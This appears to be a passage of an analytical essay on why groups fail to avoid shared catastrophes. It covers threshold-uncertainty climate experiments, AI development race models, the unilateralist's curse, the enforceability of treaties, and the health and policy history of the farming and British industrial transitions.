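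The experimenters then varied what the students knew. In some games the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after everyone had contributed. Students also played with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014).

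| Threshold (chips) | Loss per person | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 averted the loss | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 averted the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 averted it for certain, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | None averted it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | None averted it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | None averted it; 1 cut the risk to 93% | 18% |
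| 100–200 | €10–20 | None averted it; 3 cut the risk, at best to 80% | 25% |

The figures for a threshold of 150 and for the range from 100 to 200, with a loss of €15, are the same in both papers. The later paper probably reuses data from the earlier games. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence.

### Why an uncertain threshold did so much damage

When the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine students have given 15 each, the group is safe only if the tenth student also gives 15. Those chips cost the student €6, of which €0.75 comes back, so giving nothing would save €5.25 but lose €15. Giving is still better if the size of the loss is uncertain, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than €5.25. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

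When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip takes the group from certain loss to safety. The cheap chips add up to only 100, so the group has to buy expensive ones to lower the risk at all. Each expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. Every chip also pays each student €0.05, so the buyer spends €1 to get €0.20. The ten students together get €2 from that chip, so they would all be better off if everyone bought the expensive chips. The students therefore face a prisoners' dilemma again, even though they all still believe in the danger.

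The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can stand. If the range is *W* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 ÷ *W*. After the €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs €0.95, so buying it pays only if:

15 ÷ *W* ≥ 0.95, or *W* ≤ 15.8

The range from 145 to 155 (10 chips wide) is within the limit, while the range from 140 to 160 (20 chips wide) exceeds it. The results changed between those two ranges, as the theory had predicted. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved four and gave the other six a chance.

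Scientists who study climate tipping points, or any other danger with an unknown threshold, could therefore improve their forecasts a great deal without making cooperation more likely. The figure of 15.8 is specific to the prices in the experiment, but the formula behind it also implies that people can tolerate more uncertainty when they have more to lose. If each student had stood to lose €150, the limit would have been 158 chips, and even the widest range would have fallen within it.

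Students who knew the threshold mostly pledged what they intended to give. Those facing a wide range of possible thresholds pledged more than they intended to give, hoping that others would follow. Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold, in each case because one person gave much less than promised.

### Other players, and real governments

Later experiments have had quite different success rates. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90 percent version of the first game with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. All 24 valid groups in which everyone began with €40 reached the target, as did all 26 groups whose members began with different sums. In 2008, half of the student groups had reached it. The poorest players in the 2018 study, who started with €20,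 gave up about 71 percent of their money, and the richest, who started with €60, gave up about 47 percent.

It is unclear why the Barcelona groups did so well. They gave more than their share from the start, and their money went towards planting trees nearby, whereas the 2008 fund paid for a newspaper advertisement. In other experiments that Vicens and colleagues review, inequality did harm cooperation. In one of them, unequal groups missed the target more often until the players could tell each other their intentions.

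Repetition and communication also seem to help. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, people played a game once a day for 28 days, and a higher risk led to more cooperation and changed the players' norms. According to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, which used groups of 3, 7 and 11, even minimal communication can get people to act.

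Governments might find it harder or easier to cooperate than the students did. The students had no reason to doubt the danger, because the experimenters had created it and told them the odds. They also all stood to lose within the hour. A government may dispute the evidence, expect other countries to suffer most, or assume that the harm will come after it has left office. But governments can negotiate for years and punish each other for breaking promises, neither of which the students could do.

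The success rates are therefore poor guides to what states will do, and the gap between the 2008 students and the players in Barcelona suggests that they don't transfer well even between groups of ordinary people. The incentives should transfer better, because they depend on who pays and who benefits. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to meet that goal, much as their students did. The comparison is fair, but Barrett and Dannenberg already knew about Copenhagen when they designed the experiment, so they didn't predict its outcome.

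### A race between teams that know the danger

In a catastrophe, the students gained only the money they had saved by not buying chips. In a technological race, however, the side that takes the most risk may also win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race with AI development in mind, though they note that the model applies to other technologies in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

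In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are, so disasters in the model don't happen because teams disbelieve the danger.

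Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium at each of three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1 ÷ *n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway, which costs *ε* ÷ *n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

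*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, this gives *s* = 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team now knows it can win only by taking risks. The equilibrium is *s* = *c* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so in the two-team example each team sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and the risk of disaster, averaged over that team's possible capabilities, is one in three.

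Finally, suppose everyone has full information. The leader is ahead by a gap *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below *s*. The runner-up gets about *s* − *Δ* by overtaking and *s* × (1 − *e*) by letting the leader win, so it will stay behind only if *s* is no higher than *Δ* ÷ *e*. The leader therefore cuts its safety to that level.

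With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, a leader that kept its safety at 0.5 could be beaten by a runner-up with safety just under 0.2. The runner-up would then have nearly a 20 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore drops its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead. In the two-team example, the gap is small enough to force some cut in safety three times out of four, and the average risk of disaster is five in twelve.

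These are the risks of disaster for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, worked out from the formulas:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when a shortcut is worth taking. Cutting safety gains little on average for a team that knows nothing, but much more for one that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But when teams dislike each other less and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own, though it is safest if nobody knows anything.

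The results depend heavily on the enmity between teams, *e*. With two teams that know everything, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent, and at zero enmity the teams have no reason to race. Full enmity is an extreme assumption, because it means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in a future race could still come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if they think falling behind is unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the danger harder to debate in public.

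There is little evidence on how real people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. However, the race was short, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, and the main effects came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

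In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, but real competitors can stop partway. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that decide how far to take a dangerous technology. If stopping ends the danger, firms stop sooner when the danger is greater. If the danger would continue anyway, they stop only when the next step would increase it, so a high but constant risk does not make them stop.

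A warning that everyone is in grave danger could prolong the race, because firms that already live with great danger have little left to lose. Suppose a firm earns 1 unit a year and discounts future income by 5 percent a year. If its yearly risk of ruin is 1 percent, its future income is worth 1 ÷ 0.06 = 16.7, and one more percentage point of risk lowers that by 2.4. If the risk is 20 percent, its future income is worth 4, and one more point lowers that by only 0.15.

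### When the most optimistic actor decides

Restraint can also fail among people who aren't trying to beat each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that releasing the particles would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and releases them, which lowers temperatures for everyone.

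In their model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent random error. If *p* is the probability that one actor wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the probability that somebody does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 16 percent with one actor, about 50 percent with four, 58 percent with five, and 97 percent with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone.

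Introducing wild rabbits to Australia was a decision of this kind. Many people could have done it in the mid-nineteenth century, but hardly anyone had when Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of agricultural land.

The percentages are too high if the actors share the same errors. Twenty governments that all rely on one report will be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one acts falls back to 16 percent. Real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared errors.

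A majority vote largely removes the problem. With five actors and the same figures, the vote would go wrong only if at least three were wrong at once, which happens about 3 percent of the time. When a vote is impossible, each actor can require a higher estimate before acting, and this threshold should rise with the number of others who could act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that people who allow for the curse can avoid it. But an actor has to know that others are in the same position and have so far declined to act, and secrecy can hide this.

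The same arithmetic works against treaties that need every member's consent, because the most pessimistic member decides. If five governments each make errors of the same size in judging a treaty with a true value of +1, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will veto it. Requiring unanimity can therefore prevent an agreement on restraint about as easily as a single optimist can break one.

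Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They also acknowledge a serious objection, that much of what we now call progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same objection, citing examples such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that social pressure already makes people conform too much. It also says that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor in dangerous fields such as weapons technology, where people widely understand the harm.

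Lists of heroes are biased in the same way as lists of prophets, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right, and nobody has counted those who were wrong. Even so, the case for caution is much stronger for a technology that cannot be withdrawn after release than for a book or a leaked document, and a rule limited to such technologies would not have applied to Schindler or Tubman.

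### What makes an agreement enforceable

An agreement to hold back lasts only if each party expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. The four main ways governments can bring that about are monitoring, penalties, side payments and keeping the number of parties small.

Monitoring works by shortening the time for which cheating pays. Go back to the two sides that doubt the danger and would earn 4 by racing alone. Suppose that they make the choice every year, and that each year's payoff counts for 90 percent of the previous year's. If one side cheats, it earns 4 a year until the other finds out after *L* years, and from then on both race and earn 1. Its weighted average is:

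4 × (1 − 0.9ᴸ) + 1 × 0.9ᴸ

If each year counts for 90 percent of the one before, breaking the agreement yields less than the 3 from keeping it as long as 0.9ᴸ is above one third, where L is the number of years before the violation is discovered. Discovery within ten years is therefore soon enough. If each year counts for only 70 percent of the one before, perhaps because the leaders expect to lose office, discovery has to come within three years.

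*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. It suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals learn of a breach sooner, which would make it easier to agree on a slower pace. But in the model, the companies could all still race, however quickly they learn of breaches.

Information increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, but that information is about how capable a rival is, which tells a team how close the race is. Here, the information is about whether a rival has kept its word, which lets a team respond if it hasn't. Inspectors would ideally report whether a rival has kept its word without revealing how capable it is, but a visit to a laboratory is likely to reveal both.

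Monitoring fails when a short lead is enough to win for good, because the other side finds out too late to respond. Distrust can also make monitoring fail. In *Racing to Ruin*, delayed observation sometimes prolongs the race only briefly, but if firms doubt that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium may end in ruin.

A penalty lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 4 − *d* × *F*, where *d* is the probability that inspectors catch a cheat and *F* is the penalty. An expected penalty of 2 lowers the payoff to 2, which has the same effect as persuading both sides that the danger is real. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty has to be 4. The two sides are still in an assurance game, so each has to expect the other to comply before it will cooperate.

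Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments need such penalties when a threshold is too uncertain for the fear of crossing it to make them cooperate. They offer the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that did not join, as a model. Common technical standards can have a similar effect if each country gains more from adopting them as more countries do. This happened with the rules that limited oil discharges from tankers.

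Penalties fail when nobody is willing or able to impose them. Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that apply them, and a great power can retaliate. States must usually consent to the system that would punish them, and the Soviet Union refused when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* recommends letting cooperators punish a defector without abandoning their own cooperation. That can be difficult in an arms race, because the obvious response to a rival's new weapon is to build one too, which brings about the harm the agreement was supposed to prevent.

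Side payments make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to include a promise by the winner to share its gains. If two teams have full enmity and the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, the loser gets half as much as the winner. This has the same effect as lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5. When both teams' capabilities are public and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 23 percent.

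A promise to share the profits has to be credible before the race begins, but the winner may be able to ignore it afterwards. Money is also easier to share than power. A government that fears domination by its rival gains little from a promise of a third of the profits.

Most of these problems are easier to solve when there are few actors. In the race model, reducing the number of fully informed teams from five to two lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. A harmful action that any one actor could take is also less likely with two actors than with five, and there are fewer parties to inspect. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, smaller groups start contributing at lower levels of risk than larger ones.

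Having fewer actors is not always safer, however. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner among many teams is likely to be capable enough to win while taking precautions. Two bitter rivals may also be harder to reconcile than five indifferent ones. With everyone's capability public and *μ* = 2, two teams with full enmity run a 42 percent risk of disaster, while five teams with *e* = 0.1 run a risk of about 12 percent. A small group may also grow, because as a technology gets cheaper, more people who never signed an agreement can build it.

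## Farming and industry: slow transitions without a moment of decision

The people in these games and models all know that they face a choice, but hardly anyone did during the two transitions that changed human life most, the spread of farming and the industrialisation of Britain. Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land in the Middle East, and reached most of the inhabited world over the following millennia. Industrialisation took about a century. Both eventually supported far larger populations but seem to have harmed the health of many who lived through them, although researchers disagree about how badly.

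### What skeletons show about early farmers

Children who are often hungry or ill grow into shorter adults. Archaeologists therefore estimate height from the long bones and use it as a rough measure of health. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe, dating from about 7100 BC to AD 850.

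| Period | Average height of men (skeletons) | Average height of women (skeletons) |
|---|---|---|
| Last foragers | 171.2 cm (23) | 157.5 cm (27) |
| First farmers | 163.4 cm (76) | 152.0 cm (50) |
| Bronze Age | 164.6 cm (54) | 154.4 cm (40) |
| Iron Age | 163.5 cm (26) | 152.8 cm (32) |
| Early Middle Ages | 166.6 cm (17) | 158.5 cm (23) |

Women took about 6,000 years to regain the foragers' height, and the men in this sample never did. The foragers may not have been typical. They came from two settlements three kilometres apart on the Danube in Serbia, where fish were plentiful, and they seem to have been taller than foragers in western Europe. But an earlier comparison that used foragers from other parts of Europe found a similar drop in height.

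Heights fell in many other places too. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found a decline in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Height stayed the same or rose in some regions, and some of the less clear-cut cases involved wet-rice farming.

Average height can fall without health getting worse, because height also depends heavily on genes. Many of Europe's first farmers were migrants, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* finds that European foragers were genetically taller than the farmers who followed them. Some of the change in the skeletons therefore reflects a change in population rather than worse conditions in childhood.

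To separate the two causes, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the actual heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to foragers, the first farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than predicted. When the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The sample included only 23 foragers and 46 early farmers, and the genetic scores explained just 8 percent of the variation in height. The result suggests that early farmers grew up in worse conditions than foragers, but it is far from proof.

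There are good reasons to expect early farmers to have been less healthy than foragers. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that they faced a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients, and lived in settled villages where infections spread more easily. In the farming communities that Macintosh and colleagues studied, women also ate less meat than men, had worse teeth and died younger. But at Çatalhöyük in Turkey, one of the best-known early farming settlements, *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* reports that interruptions in tooth growth, a sign of childhood illness or hunger, were milder than among the earlier foragers in the same study.

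Archaeologists have also relied on small pits in the skull, which they long took as a sign of anaemia. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, using scans of 375 adults among the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. The 6 percent with pits in their eye sockets had weaker immune systems and a higher risk of tuberculosis. But neither these pits nor those elsewhere on the skull were associated with anaemia, so the evidence for older claims that farming made adults anaemic is doubtful.

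A further difficulty is the "osteological paradox", which James Wood and colleagues described in 1992. Bones take time to show the effects of an illness, so a person who dies quickly leaves a skeleton that looks healthy. For example, 100 children in each of two villages might catch the same infection. In the first village, 80 die within days and the 20 survivors have marks on their bones for life. In the second, where the children are better fed, 30 die and 70 survive with marks. Once everyone has died, 20 percent of the skeletons in the first cemetery have marks and 70 percent in the second, although the second village was healthier. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) finds that most researchers mention this problem and then interpret the bones much as before.

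Early farmers may also have been shorter because having more children, or fighting disease, left their bodies with less energy for growth. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found smaller bodies among early farmers around the central Mediterranean at a time when fertility was rising, and suggests this explanation.

Farming probably harmed health in many regions, at least in Europe, where the samples are best. This doesn't establish that early farmers led worse lives overall, because we can learn little from bones about how people valued a stored harvest or a larger family. Studies of living people provide some indirect evidence about work. Among the Agta of the Philippines, people who spend more time farming have less leisure, and children in farming societies generally start work earlier than foragers' children, as *Contemporary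 small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* notes.

### Why no generation could see the change

In northern India, according to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, food production began to replace foraging about 8,000 years ago and became the main way of living about 4,000 years ago. The transition took about 160 generations, assuming 25 years per generation. Someone born midway through would have seen their parents and grandparents plant some crops and gather some wild food, and would have had no reason to think a transition was under way.

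Farming brought real gains at first. A family that planted grain near its camp had more to eat that year and could store some for the winter. Settled mothers also had children closer together, because they no longer had to carry a toddler from camp to camp.

A population can grow fast enough to transform a region but too slowly for the people living there to notice. If a village of 200 grows by 0.1 percent a year, it gains about five people in a generation. After 2,000 years it has nearly 1,500 people, enough for several villages that compete for land.

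Many of the worst harms could appear only after such growth. Measles can persist only among several hundred thousand people in regular contact, because in smaller groups it soon runs out of people to infect. The first cattle herders could not have predicted it. Measles descends from a cattle virus, and in 2020 the geneticist Ariane Düx and her colleagues estimated that the two separated around the sixth century BC, several thousand years after people first kept cattle.

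Hierarchy also took a long time to develop. In 2017, Timothy Kohler and colleagues compared house sizes at archaeological sites using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households are equal and close to 1 when one household has nearly everything. They found typical values of about 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale gardeners and 0.35 for full farmers. House size is an imperfect measure of wealth, but graves and palaces suggest the same order.

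People who took up farming late had better evidence about its effects than the first farmers, who had nobody to watch. Foraging and farming existed side by side for at least a thousand years along the stretch of the Danube where the foragers Macintosh and colleagues studied had lived. A fisherman there who traded with farmers could have noticed that they were shorter, worked hard and buried many children, though he couldn't have known how much of this was due to farming.

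### How farming became hard to give up

*Lock-in* occurs when people can no longer give up a technology without more hardship than they would accept. Farming caused lock-in by increasing the population. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The 50 people living there start farming, and their population grows by 0.1 percent a year. For the first few generations, they could return to foraging with little hardship. After about 700 years there are 100 people, and returning to foraging would leave half without food. After 3,000 years there are 1,000, and it would leave 950 without food.

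These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the timing was unfortunate. Farming was easiest to give up in the early centuries, when people could see its benefits and hardly any of its harms. By the time epidemics and kings arrived, abandoning it would have killed most of the population.

The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller have argued that many farmers in Neolithic Britain largely gave up cereals after about 3300 BC and lived on cattle and wild foods such as hazelnuts. The population seems to have been falling at the time. If they are right, lock-in was reversible when the population was low enough, as the valley example implies.

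Competition gave people a second reason not to give up farming. If the people of one valley had refused to farm, their population would have stayed at 50 while their neighbours grew to 1,000. The neighbours could then have taken the valley, even if they were short and sickly. In Europe, newcomers did replace or absorb many foragers. *Ancient genomics* describes an early farmer buried in Sweden about 5,000 years ago who was more closely related to southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived in Sweden at around the same time. Farming communities spread from western Hungary to France within about 500 years, or roughly 50 kilometres per generation.

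DNA can't show how much of this replacement was violent. Foragers and farmers often lived near each other for centuries and had children together. Even foragers who foresaw every harm of farming and refused it would have had to live beside people who accepted it. It is hard to name a person or group who could have stopped everyone else from farming, even if farming was a mistake, as Jared Diamond argued.

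### Wages, heights and deaths in industrial Britain

Industrialisation was much faster, and people left far better records of it. Even so, historians have argued for over a century about whether British workers gained anything from it before about 1840.

The optimists Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's 1998 estimates were much lower. After allowing for unemployment, larger families and the cost of living in towns, he found that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark then published a series that rose faster than Feinstein's, and Robert Allen rebuilt the price index and got results close to Feinstein's. Much of the disagreement is about what workers bought and how much they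 paid, especially for food and rent.

Allen (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. He calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester in 1845. During this period, a worker's real wage would have risen by about 6 percent over a 30-year working life. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew by 123 percent, or about 49 percent over 30 years.

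Flat wages don't show that industry made workers poorer, because England's population doubled between 1780 and 1840, and without the new industries wages might well have fallen. Real wages fell steeply in the sixteenth century, when the population also grew quickly. War with France, which lasted for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, raised taxes and food prices too. The wage figures are good evidence that workers waited two generations for much improvement, but weaker evidence that industry caused the delay.

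Height records suggest that health got worse. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that military recruits born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born just before. Such records have a problem much like the osteological paradox. Men volunteered for the army when they had no better option, so if more tall, healthy men found good jobs in industry, recruits would have become shorter even if the population as a whole had not. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz think this could explain much of the apparent decline.

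The evidence on deaths is the strongest. In 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. His comparison exaggerates the difference, because a fast-growing town has many small children, whose deaths lower the average even if the risk at each age is the same. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney avoided this problem by estimating life expectancy at birth. They found that life expectancy in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly exceed 35 until the 1870s. Until then, life expectancy in England and Wales as a whole stayed near 41.

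Historians dispute how much of the drop in the 1830s was due to industry. Romola Davenport argues that deaths of young children rose in the countryside too, probably because scarlet fever had become more dangerous. But cities were still deadlier than the countryside, and industry drew millions of people into them. In a population of constant size, a life expectancy of 30 means about 33 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and one of 41 means about 24. For a city of 300,000, roughly the size of Manchester in 1851, the difference is about 2,700 deaths a year.

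### What contemporaries foresaw

The best economists of the time did not foresee industrialisation, even after it had begun. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines went into operation. Smith expected growth to stop once a country had as much capital and as many people as its land could support. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply.

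David Ricardo described the mechanism most clearly in 1817. As the population grows, farmers have to cultivate worse land, so food becomes more expensive. Employers must then pay higher wages to keep their workers alive, and their profits shrink until they stop investing. This was a good account of every economy up to then. But between 1801 and 1901, the population of Great Britain grew from 10.5 million to 37 million and became much richer.

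The historian E. A. Wrigley explains that the economists assumed an economy that got nearly all its energy from land, as food, fodder and firewood. He estimates that replacing the coal burned in 1850 with firewood would have required woodland covering about one and a half times the area of England and Wales. Industry was therefore locked in by then, because the country could not have gone back to wood and horses and kept its people alive.

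Contemporaries were better at identifying particular harms. Smith warned that a worker who spent his life repeating a few simple operations would lose the habit of thinking, and he wanted the state to pay for schools. Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter admitting that it was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

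The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, correctly predicted that new machines, and employers who used them to make cheap goods with untrained labour, would destroy their trades. In Bolton, hand-loom weavers' average pay fell from 33 shillings a week in 1795 to 5 shillings and sixpence in the early 1830s, and most of the trade had gone by the middle of the century. But the Luddites did not foresee that many of their grandchildren would earn more in factories than the weavers ever had.

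The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Weavers also asked Parliament for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons refused in 1808 and again in the 1830s. A minimum wage would probably not have saved hand weaving, but public support for weavers who were too old to retrain would have eased the hardship of its decline.

Other confident predictions failed. Engels wrote in 1845 that a violent revolution in England was certain and close. None came, partly because wages began to rise and Parliament began to pass the laws reformers wanted.

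### Preventing a transition and reducing its harm

*Preventing* a transition means stopping the technology from changing how people live, while *mitigating* it means letting the change go ahead and reducing the harm. The Luddites tried to prevent the transition, at least in their own trades. The reformers who shortened working hours and improved drains tried to mitigate it, and they were far more successful.

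In 1784, after an outbreak of fever at a cotton mill near Manchester, local magistrates consulted a group of doctors led by Thomas Percival. The doctors blamed crowding, bad air and children's long working hours. The magistrates then resolved to stop sending pauper children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. An Act of 1802 limited pauper apprentices to twelve hours a day, but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, who seldom inspected the mills. Parliament did not pay for inspectors until 1833, under a new law that also banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day.

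Employers objected that shorter hours would ruin them. The economist Nassau Senior made the most famous calculation in 1837, for a mill that ran eleven and a half hours a day. He reckoned that the first ten and a half hours only covered the mill's costs, and concluded that all the profit came from the last hour. He wrongly treated the cost of raw cotton as fixed, when a mill that runs for less time uses less cotton. Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing.

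Some mill owners supported these laws. If only one owner shortened the working day, he risked losing business to rivals, but a law that applied to every mill removed much of that risk. The players in the experiments lacked this kind of enforced agreement. Parliament could impose one because nearly all the competitors were in one country.

The effect of the factory laws is less clear. The share of cotton workers under thirteen fell from about 13 percent in 1835 to about 5 percent in 1838, but some parents lied about their children's ages. Clark Nardinelli argues that rising family incomes and better machines would have ended most child labour anyway, and that the Act only hastened its decline. Even so, hastening it by ten years would have kept many children out of the factories.

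Reformers could reduce disease without understanding its cause. Chadwick's campaign for clean towns succeeded even though he wrongly believed that foul smells caused disease. He therefore wanted piped water and sewers to carry filth away, which was usually the right remedy. But his theory also led him to have London's sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank, and this probably worsened the cholera epidemic of 1848–49.

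### Could anyone have steered industrialisation?

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk on choosing between causes, Garfinkel (2018) doubts that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to make industrialisation go well in a way that still mattered today. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he adds that this is even clearer for someone living when farming began. The Englishman might have tried to influence which country industrialised first, or to spread inventions faster. But Britain's lead faded within two centuries, and the institutions of the time may have been too strong for anyone to change.

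The argument is even stronger for someone in 1700. Thomas Newcomen had not yet built his steam engine and there were no cotton mills, so even the first of the four conditions for avoidance, evidence in time, was missing. Banning steam engines without that evidence would also have meant giving up the gains that came later, and other countries might have built the engines anyway.

But that doesn't mean people had to accept the harms, since remedies for several of them were available long before Parliament required their use.

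| Harm | Clear evidence | Remedy available | First effective national law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwork of children in cotton mills | 1784 | Shorter hours, 1784 | 1833 | 49 years |
| Cancer and accidents among boys who climbed chimneys | 1775 | Long brushes, 1803 | 1875 | 72 years |
| Acid gas from factories making soda for soap and glass | 1820s | Towers that absorb the gas, 1836 | 1863 | 27 years |
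| Filthy water and drains in towns | 1842 | Pipes and sewers, known since antiquity | 1875 | 33 years |

(The delay runs from the date when both the evidence and the remedy existed.)

This list benefits from hindsight. All four campaigns ended in a law, and the list leaves out complaints that were mistaken or had no effect. The remedies also had costs. Poor families depended on their children's wages, and ratepayers had to pay for sewers. But some of the costs were small. Soda manufacturers met the requirement to absorb 95 percent of their acid gas almost at once, and they could sell some of what they captured.

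If clean water and sewers could have prevented a third of the 2,700 extra deaths a year in a city of Manchester's size, then the 33-year delay between Chadwick's report and the Public Health Act of 1875 led to about 30,000 avoidable deaths in that one city. The true number depends on how fast anyone could have built the sewers and how well they would have worked, but this estimate would have to be far too high for the delay to look reasonable.

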